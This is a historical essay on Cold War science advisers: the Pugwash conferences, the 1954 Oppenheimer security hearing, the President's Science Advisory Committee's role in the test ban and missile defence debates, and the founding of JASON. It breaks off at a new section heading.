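A Soviet delegate was useful to the Americans because he could reach the Kremlin. He had that access because the authorities trusted him, partly because he repeated official policy often enough. But the Americans would stop taking him seriously if that was all he did. If he strayed too far from official policy, he would not get to come again. Someone like Millionshchikov had to judge in each conversation how much he could concede.

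Western scientists had the opposite problem. They could criticise their governments freely, but officials often ignored them. The committee therefore tried to invite people with government connections, and from about 1960 the American and British governments began to send some of their own advisers, including Jerome Wiesner, who later advised Kennedy on weapon locks. This made ideas more likely to reach someone in power, but it also let governments restrict their advisers' participation. In the early 1960s the State Department barred scientists who sat on an official arms control board from holding separate talks with Soviet colleagues through Pugwash.

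McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, was openly hostile to Pugwash. In 1964 he refused to have President Johnson send the conference a greeting, although Kennedy had sent greetings to earlier conferences, and senior American members took the refusal as a warning. After the 1965 meeting in Venice, the physicist Bernard Feld wrote to Rabinowitch that he had taken "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" than usual because he felt that many people in Washington were treating the conference as a test. Feld had deliberately held back some of his views from Soviet delegates who had come to hear what independent American scientists thought.

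## Can an adviser dissent safely? The Oppenheimer hearing

Whether Feld's caution in Venice was justified depends on what happens to advisers who displease their governments. Defenders of inside advice hold that officials grant clearances because they want frank opinions, and that an adviser who protects secrets and argues through the proper channels has little to fear. Critics answer that a clearance gives the government a weapon against the adviser, because it comes with a file on his whole life that an official who dislikes his advice can reexamine.

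Both sides of the debate over whether advisers can dissent safely cite the case of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who lost his security clearance in 1954. In its decision, the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) insisted that he had been "entitled to his opinion" on the hydrogen bomb.

### Who wanted him out

By 1953 Oppenheimer had left the GAC and was only a consultant to the AEC, on a contract that ran until 30 June 1954. But he still had his security clearance, and important people still listened to him.

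Oppenheimer had made enemies well before then. He had contributed to the GAC's 1949 report, to the study that upset the Air Force by recommending less reliance on big bombs, and to another study the Air Force disliked, which recommended better air defences. Early in 1953 President Eisenhower read a report from a panel Oppenheimer chaired and for a while liked its recommendation that officials be candid with the public about the arms race.

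Lewis Strauss had fought Oppenheimer over the hydrogen bomb. He also had a personal grievance, because at a congressional hearing in 1949 Oppenheimer had ridiculed his objections to exporting radioactive isotopes. When Eisenhower made him chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Strauss said he could not do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the programme, according to the online history *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*.

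Strauss got his opportunity from William Borden, a lawyer who had run the staff of the congressional atomic energy committee. On 7 November 1953 Borden wrote to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The FBI thought Borden had distorted many of his facts, but still considered Oppenheimer a serious security threat. An AEC security official said the letter contained nothing new and some of it was stupid.

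Eisenhower worried about the letter's political consequences as well as whether it was true. His attorney general had just accused Truman of protecting a Communist spy, and Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was hunting for Communists in government, might soon find out that Eisenhower had been warned about Oppenheimer. On 3 December the president ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secret information.

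### The charges

On 21 December Strauss and the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, showed Oppenheimer a list of charges and hoped he would resign. Oppenheimer had less than a day to decide. He discussed it with two lawyers, in an office that the FBI had bugged at Strauss's request, and then refused to resign. He wrote that resigning would mean agreeing that he was not fit to serve the government.

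The formal letter followed on 23 December. Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security clearance review* counts 24 allegations in the case. Most were about the years before Oppenheimer went to Los Alamos, when his wife, his brother and several of his students were or had been Communists and he gave money to causes through the party.

Nichols's final charge was that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral, technical and political grounds, continued to oppose it after Truman had decided to go ahead, and persuaded other scientists not to work on it. This charge alarmed scientists most, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name*.

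The most damaging charge was about his friend Haakon Chevalier, who taught French at Berkeley. In late 1942 or early 1943 an acquaintance named George Eltenton asked Chevalier to find out whether Oppenheimer would pass technical information to the Soviet Union. When Chevalier raised it, Oppenheimer refused outright, but he told nobody for about eight months. In August 1943 he reported Eltenton's interest to Colonel Boris Pash, an army security officer. He would not name Chevalier, and he invented a story of three approaches. He gave General Groves Chevalier's name that December, when Groves ordered him to. In 1946 he told the FBI that the story he had given Pash was false.

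### How the hearing worked

The case went to a Personnel Security Board of three men: university president Gordon Gray, businessman Thomas Morgan and chemist Ward Evans. They sat in Washington from 12 April to 6 May 1954 and heard forty witnesses. The hearing was formally an inquiry, not a trial, so the board did not have to follow a court's rules of evidence.

Strauss chose the board's members and went outside the AEC to hire Roger Robb, an aggressive trial lawyer, to present the case against Oppenheimer. Before the hearing opened, Robb spent a week going through the files with the board, while Oppenheimer's lawyers were excluded.

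The FBI eavesdropped on the defence throughout. Its liaison delivered at least 273 wiretap reports to Strauss or Robb in the first half of 1954, so Robb knew what Oppenheimer was discussing with his lawyers. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Seventeen* cites FBI files suggesting that agents had also tapped Oppenheimer's home telephone, although the AEC's official historians wrote that he at least had privacy inside his home.

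Lloyd Garrison, who led the defence, had no clearance, partly because he decided in February not to ask for one. When he changed his mind on 26 March, Nichols told him there was no longer time for the background check, though Robb had got his clearance in eight days. Garrison also asked for documents in advance and got none of them. Robb then had some of them declassified in the hearing room and read them aloud.

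This mattered because the board was judging Oppenheimer's honesty. Robb would ask him what he had said in a conversation eleven years earlier, and only Robb had the transcript in front of him. Whenever Oppenheimer's answer differed from the transcript, he looked evasive. Tribune's *The Inquisition of Oppenheimer* (2024) reproduces an exchange in which Robb asked whether Oppenheimer had told Pash about a man attached to the Soviet consulate. He did not remember doing so but would not deny it. Robb then told him, "we have a record of your voice."

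However, Oppenheimer had already testified that the story was false before Robb produced the recording, so the recording did not expose the main lie.

### What the witnesses said

Thirty-eight people testified besides Oppenheimer and his wife. By the count in the Federation of American Scientists' *Special Oppenheimer Issue* (1954), only Borden accused him of disloyalty. Thirty said he was not a security risk and five said he was.

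Edward Teller, the best known of the five, said he had always assumed Oppenheimer was loyal but had often found his actions confusing. He wanted the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more" (Atomic Archive's *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). Gray pressed him on whether Oppenheimer should keep his clearance. Teller saw no reason to deny it if the question was about Oppenheimer's intentions, but if it was about his wisdom and judgement since 1945, "one would be wiser not to grant clearance".

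Garrison pointed out that this was an objection to Oppenheimer's advice. An adviser can be wrong about the hydrogen bomb and still keep secrets, and the sensible response to bad advice is to stop consulting the person who gives it. According to The New York Review of Books, Teller had also complained to the FBI in private, and his complaints formed the basis of the hydrogen bomb charges.

James Conant, who had written the GAC majority's annex against the bomb, also disputed the suspicion behind those charges, that Oppenheimer had opposed the bomb out of sympathy for Moscow. Conant argued that such sympathy would have shown in Oppenheimer's other advice, which had been realistic about the Soviet threat and thoroughly anti-Soviet.

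### The two votes

On 27 May the board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. All three members agreed that he was loyal, and the report credited him with unusual discretion. But Gray and Morgan found that he had shown a serious disregard for security rules, was too easily influenced, and had been less than candid with them. They also found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. According to Time, they held that "any doubts whatsoever must be resolved in favor of the national security".

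Gray and Morgan's reasoning on the hydrogen bomb was odd. They found that Oppenheimer had neither openly opposed the project after Truman's decision nor refused to cooperate. But they concluded that his lack of enthusiasm had slowed the work, because other scientists knew he had been against it and he never told them he had changed his mind. They also worried that he had exceeded his role as a scientific adviser by being so persuasive on nontechnical matters. Evans thought there was "absolutely nothing in the testimony" to show that he had hindered the bomb, and he called the decision a black mark on the country.

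Garrison asked how any scientist could risk advising the government if a board might later judge him on his enthusiasm. Nichols seems to have seen the problem. When he passed the case to the AEC in June, he recommended against clearance but said that Oppenheimer's opinions had nothing to do with it.

The AEC's commissioners voted four to one against reinstating Oppenheimer's clearance on 29 June, the day before his contract expired. Strauss, Eugene Zuckert and Joseph Campbell based their opinion on "fundamental defects" in his character and on his association with Communists. They also wrote that neither they nor the board had attached importance to his views in the 1949 debate. That is hard to reconcile with the board's report, which counted his lack of enthusiasm against him, unless a lack of enthusiasm is conduct rather than opinion. Thomas Murray wrote a separate opinion in the published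 decision, finding Oppenheimer disloyal under Murray's own definition of loyalty.

Henry Smyth voted to restore Oppenheimer's clearance. Smyth (1954), in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, argued that the only question was whether Oppenheimer might reveal secrets. Security officers had watched him for much of eleven years, reading his mail and listening to his calls, and found no sign that he had ever given a secret away. Smyth thought the Chevalier lie was inexcusable, but it was old and Oppenheimer had done nothing like it since. He wrote that the security system "is nothing to worship", because it exists to protect secrets and Oppenheimer had protected them.

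### The case for the decision

Oppenheimer's lies were serious, and his defenders sometimes give them too little attention. He ran the most secret laboratory in the country, and he told a false story about Soviet espionage to Pash, the officer whose job was to stop it. He then withheld Chevalier's name for nearly four months and admitted at the hearing that this had impeded the investigation. The majority pointed out that he had committed a crime whichever story was true, either by lying to a federal officer then or by committing perjury at the hearing.

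Nichols suspected that the later version was the false one. The story Oppenheimer told Pash made Chevalier look like part of a spy ring, which would be odd if Oppenheimer had invented it to protect a friend. Oppenheimer had also kept seeing Chevalier, most recently in Paris in December 1953. A junior technician with this record would probably have lost his clearance much sooner. The majority thought that someone who knew the nation's war plans should meet a higher standard.

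Groves gave this side its most valuable testimony. He had picked Oppenheimer for Los Alamos and said he would be amazed if Oppenheimer ever knowingly did anything disloyal. But he read the Atomic Energy Act as barring the AEC from clearing anyone who might be a danger, however useful that person was, even if the chance was only five or ten per cent. On that reading, he said, he would not clear Oppenheimer now.

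These are good reasons to refuse someone a clearance, but they don't explain why the government acted in December 1953. Groves had known about Chevalier for ten years and had kept Oppenheimer on. The AEC reviewed Oppenheimer's file in 1947 and cleared him unanimously, and a Defense Department official reviewed it in 1953 and recommended reappointing him as a consultant. An executive order had made the standard stricter that April, and the hearing did expose more contradictions in what Oppenheimer had told investigators. But Smyth found that two of the worst depended on a garbled transcript.

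The AEC also had an easier way to protect its secrets. In March, Garrison had proposed that it restore Oppenheimer's clearance and let his contract expire without consulting him. Strauss and Nichols refused. A lapsed contract would have kept him away from secrets just as well, but a later administration could have rehired him without overturning a finding that he was a security risk.

### What the government withdrew in 2022

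On 16 December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Jennifer Granholm, the secretary of energy, vacated the 1954 decision. Granholm (2022), in *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, called the process flawed and said it had violated the AEC's own regulations. Her order found that these failures "were material to the fairness of the proceeding". It took no position on the merits of the case, so it supports the critics' complaint about the hearing but leaves open whether a fair board might also have voted against him.

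### Was it the dissent or the lies?

Oppenheimer lost his clearance through a combination of an awkward past, unwelcome opinions, a determined enemy in charge of the AEC and a president who was afraid of McCarthy. Opposing the hydrogen bomb did not by itself ruin an adviser. Conant had opposed it as strongly as Oppenheimer in 1949, and by 1954 he was Eisenhower's high commissioner in Germany. Fermi and Rabi had called the bomb an evil thing and kept their clearances. Oppenheimer's lies don't explain the outcome by themselves either, since officials who knew about them had left him in place for a decade.

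One case cannot show how much each of these factors contributed. It would help to compare Oppenheimer with a scientist who had a similar past but was eager to build the hydrogen bomb, or with one who had a spotless record but whom Strauss hated just as much. The Soviet government later took away Andrei Sakharov's clearance too, but under a very different system. The hearing does show that confidentiality, which insiders rely on, can fail to protect them. Oppenheimer had given his advice in secret to the people who asked for it, and four years later the government included it in the charges against him.

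### Who left and who stayed

The government lost Oppenheimer's advice, and other scientists could see that a clearance was never final. Lloyd Berkner, who ran Brookhaven National Laboratory, warned that each new review put a scientist's whole life under scrutiny again, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A-E Bill Recommitted* (1954). This had already happened to John Peters, a professor of medicine at Yale, whom two boards cleared of disloyalty in 1949 and 1952. In 1953 a third board dismissed him from his post as a consultant to the National Institutes of Health, based on unsworn testimony from people he could not identify.

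Many scientists predicted that able people would refuse to work for the government. That summer, a House subcommittee studying military research heard enough about clearances to warn that scientists' dissatisfaction might force a change in who ran the research. But there was no general exodus. Rabi and Hans Bethe, who had testified for Oppenheimer, both later sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee. James Killian, one of the subcommittee's witnesses, became Eisenhower's science adviser in 1957. Nobody knows how many less famous people quietly turned down government work.

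### Keeping quiet

Scientists who stayed could still have become more careful about what they said. The council of the American Physical Society warned in June 1954 that a frightened adviser might give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid".

Fear did not stop staff at the weapons laboratories from speaking out, at least that summer. At Los Alamos, 282 people signed a petition supporting Oppenheimer in a single day. The total reached 492, more than half of the scientific staff, and all of them depended for their clearances on the agency they were criticising. In July a group there gave Strauss a plan for reforming the system. They wanted explicit protection for dissent and freedom for scientists to raise moral arguments in any discussion, as long as they labelled them as moral.

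Signing a petition with 491 colleagues is easier than being the only person at a meeting who objects. It is very hard to find out whether advisers softened what they said in private, because people who decide not to raise an objection rarely write it down. Feld's letter about Venice is an exception.

The hearing also showed witnesses that the government might not keep their testimony confidential. Gray had promised more than thirty times that the AEC would not take the initiative in releasing the proceedings. On 15 June Strauss published all 992 pages. Garrison had earlier given the press the charges and Oppenheimer's reply, and the AEC cited this to justify publication. But Harold Green, the AEC lawyer who drafted the original charges and later resigned, wrote that a bug had picked up Oppenheimer's lawyers saying publication would devastate his image.

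### What clearances do to the people who have them

Advisers who keep their clearances can also come to depend on secret information. In late 1968, when Henry Kissinger was about to join the White House, Daniel Ellsberg, the RAND analyst who had once believed in the missile gap, explained to him how this happens. The speech appears in Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010).

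Ellsberg told him that he would soon get perhaps fifteen or twenty clearances above top secret. He would feel exhilarated, and then foolish for having written about these subjects for years without knowing any of it. That would last about two weeks. After that, he would think everyone without the clearances was a fool. It would take him two or three years to learn that the secret reports were often wrong too.

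By then, Ellsberg said, he would have stopped listening to outsiders. Whenever one of them gave him advice, he would wonder whether that person would say the same thing knowing the secrets. This is exhausting, so people give up. Since he would have to hide what he knew, he would start to think of outsiders mainly as people to manipulate, and would become "incapable of learning from most people in the world".

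Ellsberg was describing himself and the people he had worked with near the top of the government. Outside the Beltway's *Daniel Ellsberg Wants More Leaks* objects, correctly, that most people with clearances see very little secret information, but a scientist who advises presidents is an exception.

Oppenheimer had described a different problem in a 1953 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. After leaving office, Truman had publicly doubted the evidence about Soviet atomic weapons. So had two experienced men, apparently Groves and Ernest Lawrence, who no longer had access to the evidence. Oppenheimer thought they were wrong because of secrecy. If he and Ellsberg were both right, people outside the secret world are likely to make mistakes about it, and people inside will not listen to them even when they are correct.

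Oppenheimer thought the public should know roughly how many bombs there were, what they could do and how far the Soviet Union had got, though he did not want everything published. He wrote that without this information no responsible person would offer an opinion, because they would assume that somebody else knew the truth.

### Losing the right to argue in public

An adviser who knows the facts usually cannot talk about them. The law imposes some of this silence, but Ellsberg, in *Secrecy & Whistleblowing*, describes a custom that went much further. Powerful men would not trust an adviser if there was any chance he would challenge their policies in public, even without revealing a secret. Ellsberg called this the "unbreakable rule" of the executive branch and said he had followed it for a decade.

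The rule is reasonable in its purpose, because officials will not think aloud in front of someone who may later criticise them in a newspaper. But it also keeps the people who know most about a policy out of the public argument over it, and officials can lose an argument in private without anyone else finding out.

Ellsberg broke the rule completely in 1971, when he gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Other outside advisers soon worried about their own access. That July Francis Bator, a former official then at Harvard, wrote to Kissinger asking him not to restrict the clearances of "the right set of outsiders". Davis (1971), in *Francis Bator Writes on Security Clearances*, told Kissinger that Bator included himself in that group.

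## Does inside advice change decisions? The White House scientists

An adviser who accepts the rule of silence gives up arguing in public in exchange for a private hearing. That exchange looked most worthwhile at the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). Its members had access to classified information, and most had university or company jobs that did not depend on the armed forces. They could also tell a president that his agencies were wrong before he took a public position that would be embarrassing to reverse.

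### From Sputnik to the White House

A committee of scientists had been part of the Office of Defense Mobilization since 1951. Truman never asked it for advice, and its members nearly resigned together, according to *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (Rigden, 2007). The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. Eleven days later the committee, chaired by Isidor Rabi, met President Eisenhower and proposed that he appoint a science adviser supported by a committee. Eisenhower agreed, and James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became the adviser in November. The old committee soon became the larger President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC).

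Eisenhower needed his own scientists because the agencies that told him about weapons also wanted to build and test them. That November the Army asked for $6.7 billion to turn an anti-aircraft system into a missile defence. The Air Force cast doubt on the Army's system, then announced it was developing its own. Killian and his successor, George Kistiakowsky, had no missile programme of their own to promote. They saw the president easily and regularly attended National Security Council meetings, according to a paper in the Ford Library. Their prestige also reassured a frightened public, so Eisenhower had a political reason to be seen with them.

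The historian Zuoyue Wang (2007) explains in *Living in the shadow of Sputnik* that Eisenhower had chosen between two groups of scientists. Edward Teller wanted to speed up work on hydrogen weapons, while Rabi thought the United States was still ahead overall and should spend more on research and education. Eisenhower preferred Rabi's answer. This makes PSAC's influence harder to prove, because a president who picks advisers he agrees with will often seem to follow their advice.

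### Stopping the tests

Eisenhower did not always agree with Rabi, though. On 29 October 1957 Rabi told him that Soviet long-range missiles would probably carry a defective warhead, and that more tests would help the Soviet Union fix the defect. He wanted the president to consider stopping all tests immediately. He also said it had been a great mistake to accept the views of Teller and Ernest Lawrence, who had promised Eisenhower a clean bomb that June. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), Eisenhower answered that stopping would be a complete and sudden reversal, hard to explain to the public and allies. He told the rival scientists to get together.

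They did so early in 1958, on a panel chaired by Hans Bethe. Its members came from the weapons laboratories, the Air Force, the Pentagon, the AEC and the CIA, so nobody could dismiss it as a group of test-ban campaigners. The panel's March report, published in the State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, concluded that about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China could detect everything except some small underground tests, and that inspectors would also need to visit suspicious sites. The panel could not agree whether a ban would be a military advantage.

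In April PSAC went further, advising that stopping after that summer's tests would help the United States militarily, because the country was ahead and more testing would let the Soviet Union catch up. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles reported that the AEC and the Defense Department disagreed, according to a State Department record from that month.

Eisenhower faced pressure from others besides scientists. The Soviet Union announced on 31 March that it was halting its nuclear tests, which the National Security Archive says put Washington under great political pressure. Fallout also frightened people. Radioactive rain had fallen on Chicago in 1955, as Boyer (1984) recalls in *From Activism to Apathy*.

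That summer Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban. James Fisk of PSAC led the American delegation. The experts agreed on a worldwide network of 160 to 170 land stations, plus some ships. On 22 August Eisenhower called it "a most important conclusion" that supervision was technically possible, especially because the Soviet experts concurred (Eisenhower, 1958, *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*). He offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations began. When the year was nearly up, he overruled the Pentagon and the AEC and extended the suspension, Time reported. The suspension lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

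This is PSAC's best claim to have changed a decision on testing. In its 1 October 1957 newsletter, the Federation of American Scientists had judged that the chances of a test ban had disappeared for the moment. Eisenhower wanted a ban, but until Killian arrived, the scientists he heard from most had told him it would be dangerous. The Soviet halt might have forced him into some kind of pause anyway. But without PSAC, he would have had to overrule the Pentagon and the AEC on a technical question without experts of his own to support him.

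### The big hole

The Geneva experts had very little data on underground tests. They relied heavily on a single American explosion, Rainier, which the AEC had set off in a Nevada tunnel in 1957. Bethe's panel had already warned that other explosions might shake the ground much less.

New American tests that October confirmed the panel's worry. The experts had thought their network could usually distinguish a 5-kiloton underground explosion from an earthquake, but the new data raised that threshold to about 20 kilotons, roughly the yield of the Nagasaki bomb. PSAC made the problem public in January 1959. Soviet negotiators thought the experts had settled the matter and refused to reopen it.

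Then Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, found a way to cheat. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong tremor. If the bomb hangs in the middle of a large enough cavity, the blast spreads out before it reaches the walls, which flex and spring back instead of breaking. Physicists call this decoupling. Latter calculated that it could weaken the tremor by a factor of 300, so that a 20-kiloton test would look like an explosion of about 70 tons.

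Bethe supported a test ban, but he checked the theory, found it correct and had to present it to the Soviet delegation in Geneva. He was embarrassed, because presenting it implied that the Soviets might dig an enormous secret cave to cheat. An American experiment in a Mississippi salt cavity confirmed the effect in 1966, though the seismic signal was reduced by a factor closer to 70 than 300.

In February 1960 the United States proposed to avoid the problem by banning only underground tests that caused a tremor above magnitude 4.75, which American scientists equated with about 20 kilotons. Khrushchev accepted in principle, provided both sides also voluntarily stopped smaller tests. The two sides were still arguing about the details in May, when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the Paris summit collapsed.

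### How many inspections?

Even with a threshold, some tremors might be bombs. Bethe's panel had estimated that the Soviet Union and China would have about 300 such events a year above one size, and about 35 above a larger one. To be sure about any of them, inspectors would have to find the exact spot and drill for radioactive material. To get round Soviet objections, Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, suggested fixing a yearly number of visits, and the negotiators spent four years haggling over the number. The United States at one point asked for 20 and the Soviet Union offered three. By early 1963 the Americans had come down to seven. Khrushchev would not go above three, and said an American negotiator had told his side that two to four would be enough.

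Suppose that five of a year's 35 unexplained tremors are secret tests, and that inspectors visit sites at random and always recognise a test site. They have about a 70 per cent chance of catching at least one test with seven visits, and about 38 per cent with three. If there is only one secret test, the chances are 20 and about 9 per cent.

Physicists could do this sum, but they could not use it to decide whether 38 per cent was enough. That depended on how much the Soviet Union would gain from five small tests and how badly it wanted to avoid getting caught. The CIA's member of the Bethe panel thought a smaller network would deter serious cheating. Many senators wanted much more certainty, and Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty.

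### What the 1963 treaty left out

In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and agreed in less than two weeks to ban all others. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could already detect tests in the air, so the ban didn't require inspections on Soviet soil.

The idea dated back to at least 1958. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Dulles and the Chairman* records that in May of that year Lewis Strauss, who had fought a test ban for years, suggested to Dulles that the United States might promise to carry out only tests that caused no fallout. Eisenhower offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, but Khrushchev turned it down. The physics of detecting such tests had hardly changed by 1963, but the two governments had come close to war over Cuba, and Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted an agreement.

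The scientists showed that governments could police part of a ban, and helped persuade Eisenhower to stop testing while they discussed the rest. Politics determined when the treaty came and how much it covered. PSAC had wanted a ban mainly to slow the arms race, but both countries went on testing underground for decades, so the treaty did far more to reduce fallout than to slow the race.

### Ten years of refusing missile defence

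PSAC had a longer run of success against missile defence. Its members did not oppose it on principle, and at the same meeting in October 1957 Rabi had urged Eisenhower to start building a defence for the bomber bases. But after consulting Killian, Eisenhower rejected the army's larger plan because the technology was inadequate. Kennedy attacked him for this during the 1960 campaign, but once in office he listened to his own science advisers and also refused. This is strong evidence of inside influence, since Kennedy had publicly taken the other side. *Advising or Legitimizing* (1974), part of Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent*, follows the dispute from there.

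By 1967 the Joint Chiefs and senior members of Congress were demanding a missile defence system. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, brought all the past and present White House science advisers and heads of Pentagon research to President Johnson. All except John Foster, who then ran Pentagon research, advised against deployment. They could hardly have had better access or agreed much more closely, but they did not persuade Johnson. On 14 September Richard Nixon warned that if Johnson did not deploy the system, Republicans would use that against him in the 1968 election.

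Four days later McNamara announced a light system called Sentinel, supposedly to stop Chinese missiles. He spent much of the speech arguing against a heavy system meant to stop Soviet missiles, and named the scientists who had met Johnson as opponents of such a system. He did not mention that all of them except Foster opposed the light system too.

### Missiles in the suburbs

Some of the advisers took their case to the public after losing inside the government. In March 1968 Bethe and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM who had served on PSAC, published an article in *Scientific American*. Garwin describes it in *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"* as a public summary of work they had done on PSAC panels.

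Bethe and Garwin explained that an attacker could fool the defence cheaply. Space has no air to slow things down, so a light balloon travels as fast as a heavy warhead, and radar may not be able to tell them apart. An attacker could also confuse the radar with scattered metal strips or blind it with a high-altitude nuclear explosion. If the defenders waited until the atmosphere slowed the balloons, they would have only seconds left to fire. Bethe and Garwin thought that even China could manage such tricks.

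Most people had never worried about radar, but they noticed when the army began looking for sites for nuclear-armed interceptors near Boston, Chicago, Detroit and Seattle. Physicists from the Argonne laboratory, near Chicago, helped lead the opposition there and warned of accidents. Primack and von Hippel argue in *When Outsiders Can Be Effective* (1974) that the issue became popular once people saw a danger to themselves. They add that Vietnam and the rising cost of weapons had already reduced public trust in the Pentagon.

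President Nixon announced a revised system called Safeguard on 14 March 1969. It would mainly protect missile bases, and he moved the sites away from cities. These changes addressed suburban residents' complaint better than that of the scientists, who still thought the equipment would not work.

In the Senate hearings that spring, Killian, Kistiakowsky, Bethe and other former advisers testified against the system. PSAC's sitting members almost all agreed, but the administration asked them to keep their views confidential. It made an exception for Gordon MacDonald, who supported a limited deployment.

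Officials implied that independent scientists had advised them. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, told senators that he had discussed the review with the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. Two days later Panofsky testified that he and Packard had met by chance at an airport and talked for about half an hour. Panofsky thought the deployment was unwise. The administration did not consult PSAC until three days after Nixon's announcement.

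In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to deny funding for Safeguard, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew voted against it. The amendment would have failed on the tie without his vote. Congress had never come so close to stopping a major weapon that a president wanted.

The public campaign put more pressure on the government than the private meeting with Johnson had. But for a decade private advice had kept the government from deploying missile defence, when hardly anyone outside was protesting. The two also depended on each other. The senators could challenge the Pentagon because former insiders could explain what was wrong with its system, and the former insiders got a serious hearing partly because suburban voters were angry. Safeguard survived the vote, but the 1972 treaty, which Pugwash scientists had encouraged, restricted missile defence. The United States finished only one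 site and soon closed it.

### The airliner and the end of PSAC

Nixon's trouble with PSAC worsened over a supersonic airliner that the government was paying Boeing to develop. Early in 1969 he asked outside experts led by Garwin, who was back on PSAC, to review the project. They recommended ending government support. Nixon went ahead with the airliner that September and kept the report secret, according to Primack and von Hippel's chapter *The Supersonic Transport* (1974).

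The science adviser by then was Lee DuBridge, who had argued against the hydrogen bomb in 1949. He had privately opposed the airliner too, but in April 1970 he wrote to a congressman that it would be "unfortunate" to leave the impression that Garwin's report was highly critical. He told another congressman, "I am a soldier," and said he would support the president's decision.

Garwin chose instead to speak out. DuBridge had mentioned the report publicly, and congressional committees invited Garwin to testify. He did not release the report, but he gave his own views, including that one of the new airliners would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. He also wrote to newspapers and visited members of Congress.

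William Shurcliff, a physicist in Massachusetts, mattered as well as Garwin. He had no access to secret reports. He ran the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom from home in his spare time and sent newsletters to its roughly 4,000 members. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, thinks sonic booms were the key to the opponents' victory. The Senate voted against the airliner 52 to 41 in December 1970, and Congress ended the project a few months later.

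Republicans already had reason to doubt that the White House scientists were neutral. In 1964 Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner, two former science advisers, had joined a public campaign to elect Johnson. Now a serving member of PSAC had helped to defeat one of Nixon's projects. *White House Office of S&T Policy*, an article republished by the museum directors' group CAMD, says some White House aides thought the committee put scientists' interests ahead of the president's. Edward David, who had replaced DuBridge and loyally defended the airliner, resigned in 1973 because Nixon would not listen to him, Physics Today reported. Nixon abolished PSAC that year. *Science under the Trump Administration in Historical Perspective, Part I* (Wang, 2018) says he did so because the scientists had opposed many of his policies.

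### What silence bought

Nixon wanted silence for the usual reason, that officials confide less in advisers who may criticise them in public. But advisers also lose some authority by keeping quiet, because it depends on the public trusting their expertise. Former science advisers discussed this dilemma in The Scientist's *Mr. President, What About...?*

Silence was worth it under Eisenhower, who listened to PSAC and sometimes overruled the Pentagon on its advice. Wang writes that after he warned of a "scientific-technological elite" in his farewell speech, he took care to tell his advisers that he had meant the scientists who pushed for more bombs. Silence was worth much less in 1969, when PSAC's members kept quiet about a decision Nixon had made without consulting them. Herken (2000), in *Cardinal Choices*, describes presidents as alternating between accepting scientists' advice, resisting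 it and ignoring it. Advisers cannot control which kind of president they get, so a promise of silence that makes sense under one president may be a mistake under the next.

It can also help officials misrepresent them. In 1970 Foster told the Senate that a panel of scientists that included opponents of Safeguard had found that the equipment would do the job. Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, who had sat on the panel, wrote that the panel had not endorsed the system. Goldberger then testified that Safeguard was "spherically senseless", meaning it made no sense from any direction. The Pentagon released the panel's report a month later. If the two men had kept quiet, the senators would have had only Foster's version.

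Former advisers can partly solve this problem, since they know the subject and no longer have a duty to the president to keep quiet. But their knowledge goes out of date, and someone still has to object before the president decides. In 1983 Reagan announced his missile defence programme without consulting his White House Science Council. John Bardeen, a council member and physicist with two Nobel Prizes, resigned in protest.

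## Can paid advisers stay independent? JASON and the Pentagon

John Bardeen could resign from Reagan's science council without losing his livelihood, because his main job was as a university professor. The founders of JASON wanted a whole group of advisers in that position. Its members are mostly academic scientists, and since 1960 they have spent their summers studying problems for US security agencies, which pay them. Critics expect advisers paid by the Pentagon to tell its officials what they want to hear. Defenders answer that this depends on who picks the advisers and whether they can afford to lose the job.

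### How JASON is set up

Five scientists agreed on the idea for JASON at Los Alamos in December 1959 and listed the people they most wanted to work with. About 80 per cent of those they invited joined, according to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022). All of them were friends of the founders, and about a third later won a Nobel Prize. The name JASON comes from the Greek myth and is not an acronym.

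Each part of JASON's design guards against a different kind of pressure. Members have other jobs, so a sponsor who dislikes a report cannot take away their livelihood. They hold security clearances, so they can examine secret data instead of relying on an official's summary. Several agencies, including the CIA and the Census Bureau, commission studies, so JASON should be able to survive angering any one of them.

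Existing members also choose new ones, which keeps officials from filling the group with allies. In 2020, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) contrasted this with the Defense Business Board, where the Trump administration had recently appointed political allies. FAS added that independence does not guarantee JASON will be right or effective.

The design has weaknesses too. The government can revoke a member's clearance, as it revoked Oppenheimer's. People who choose their own colleagues tend to choose people like themselves, and JASON did not invite a woman to join until 1983. Members also have little control over who reads their work, since sponsors classify or restrict most of the reports.

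### An alternative to bombing

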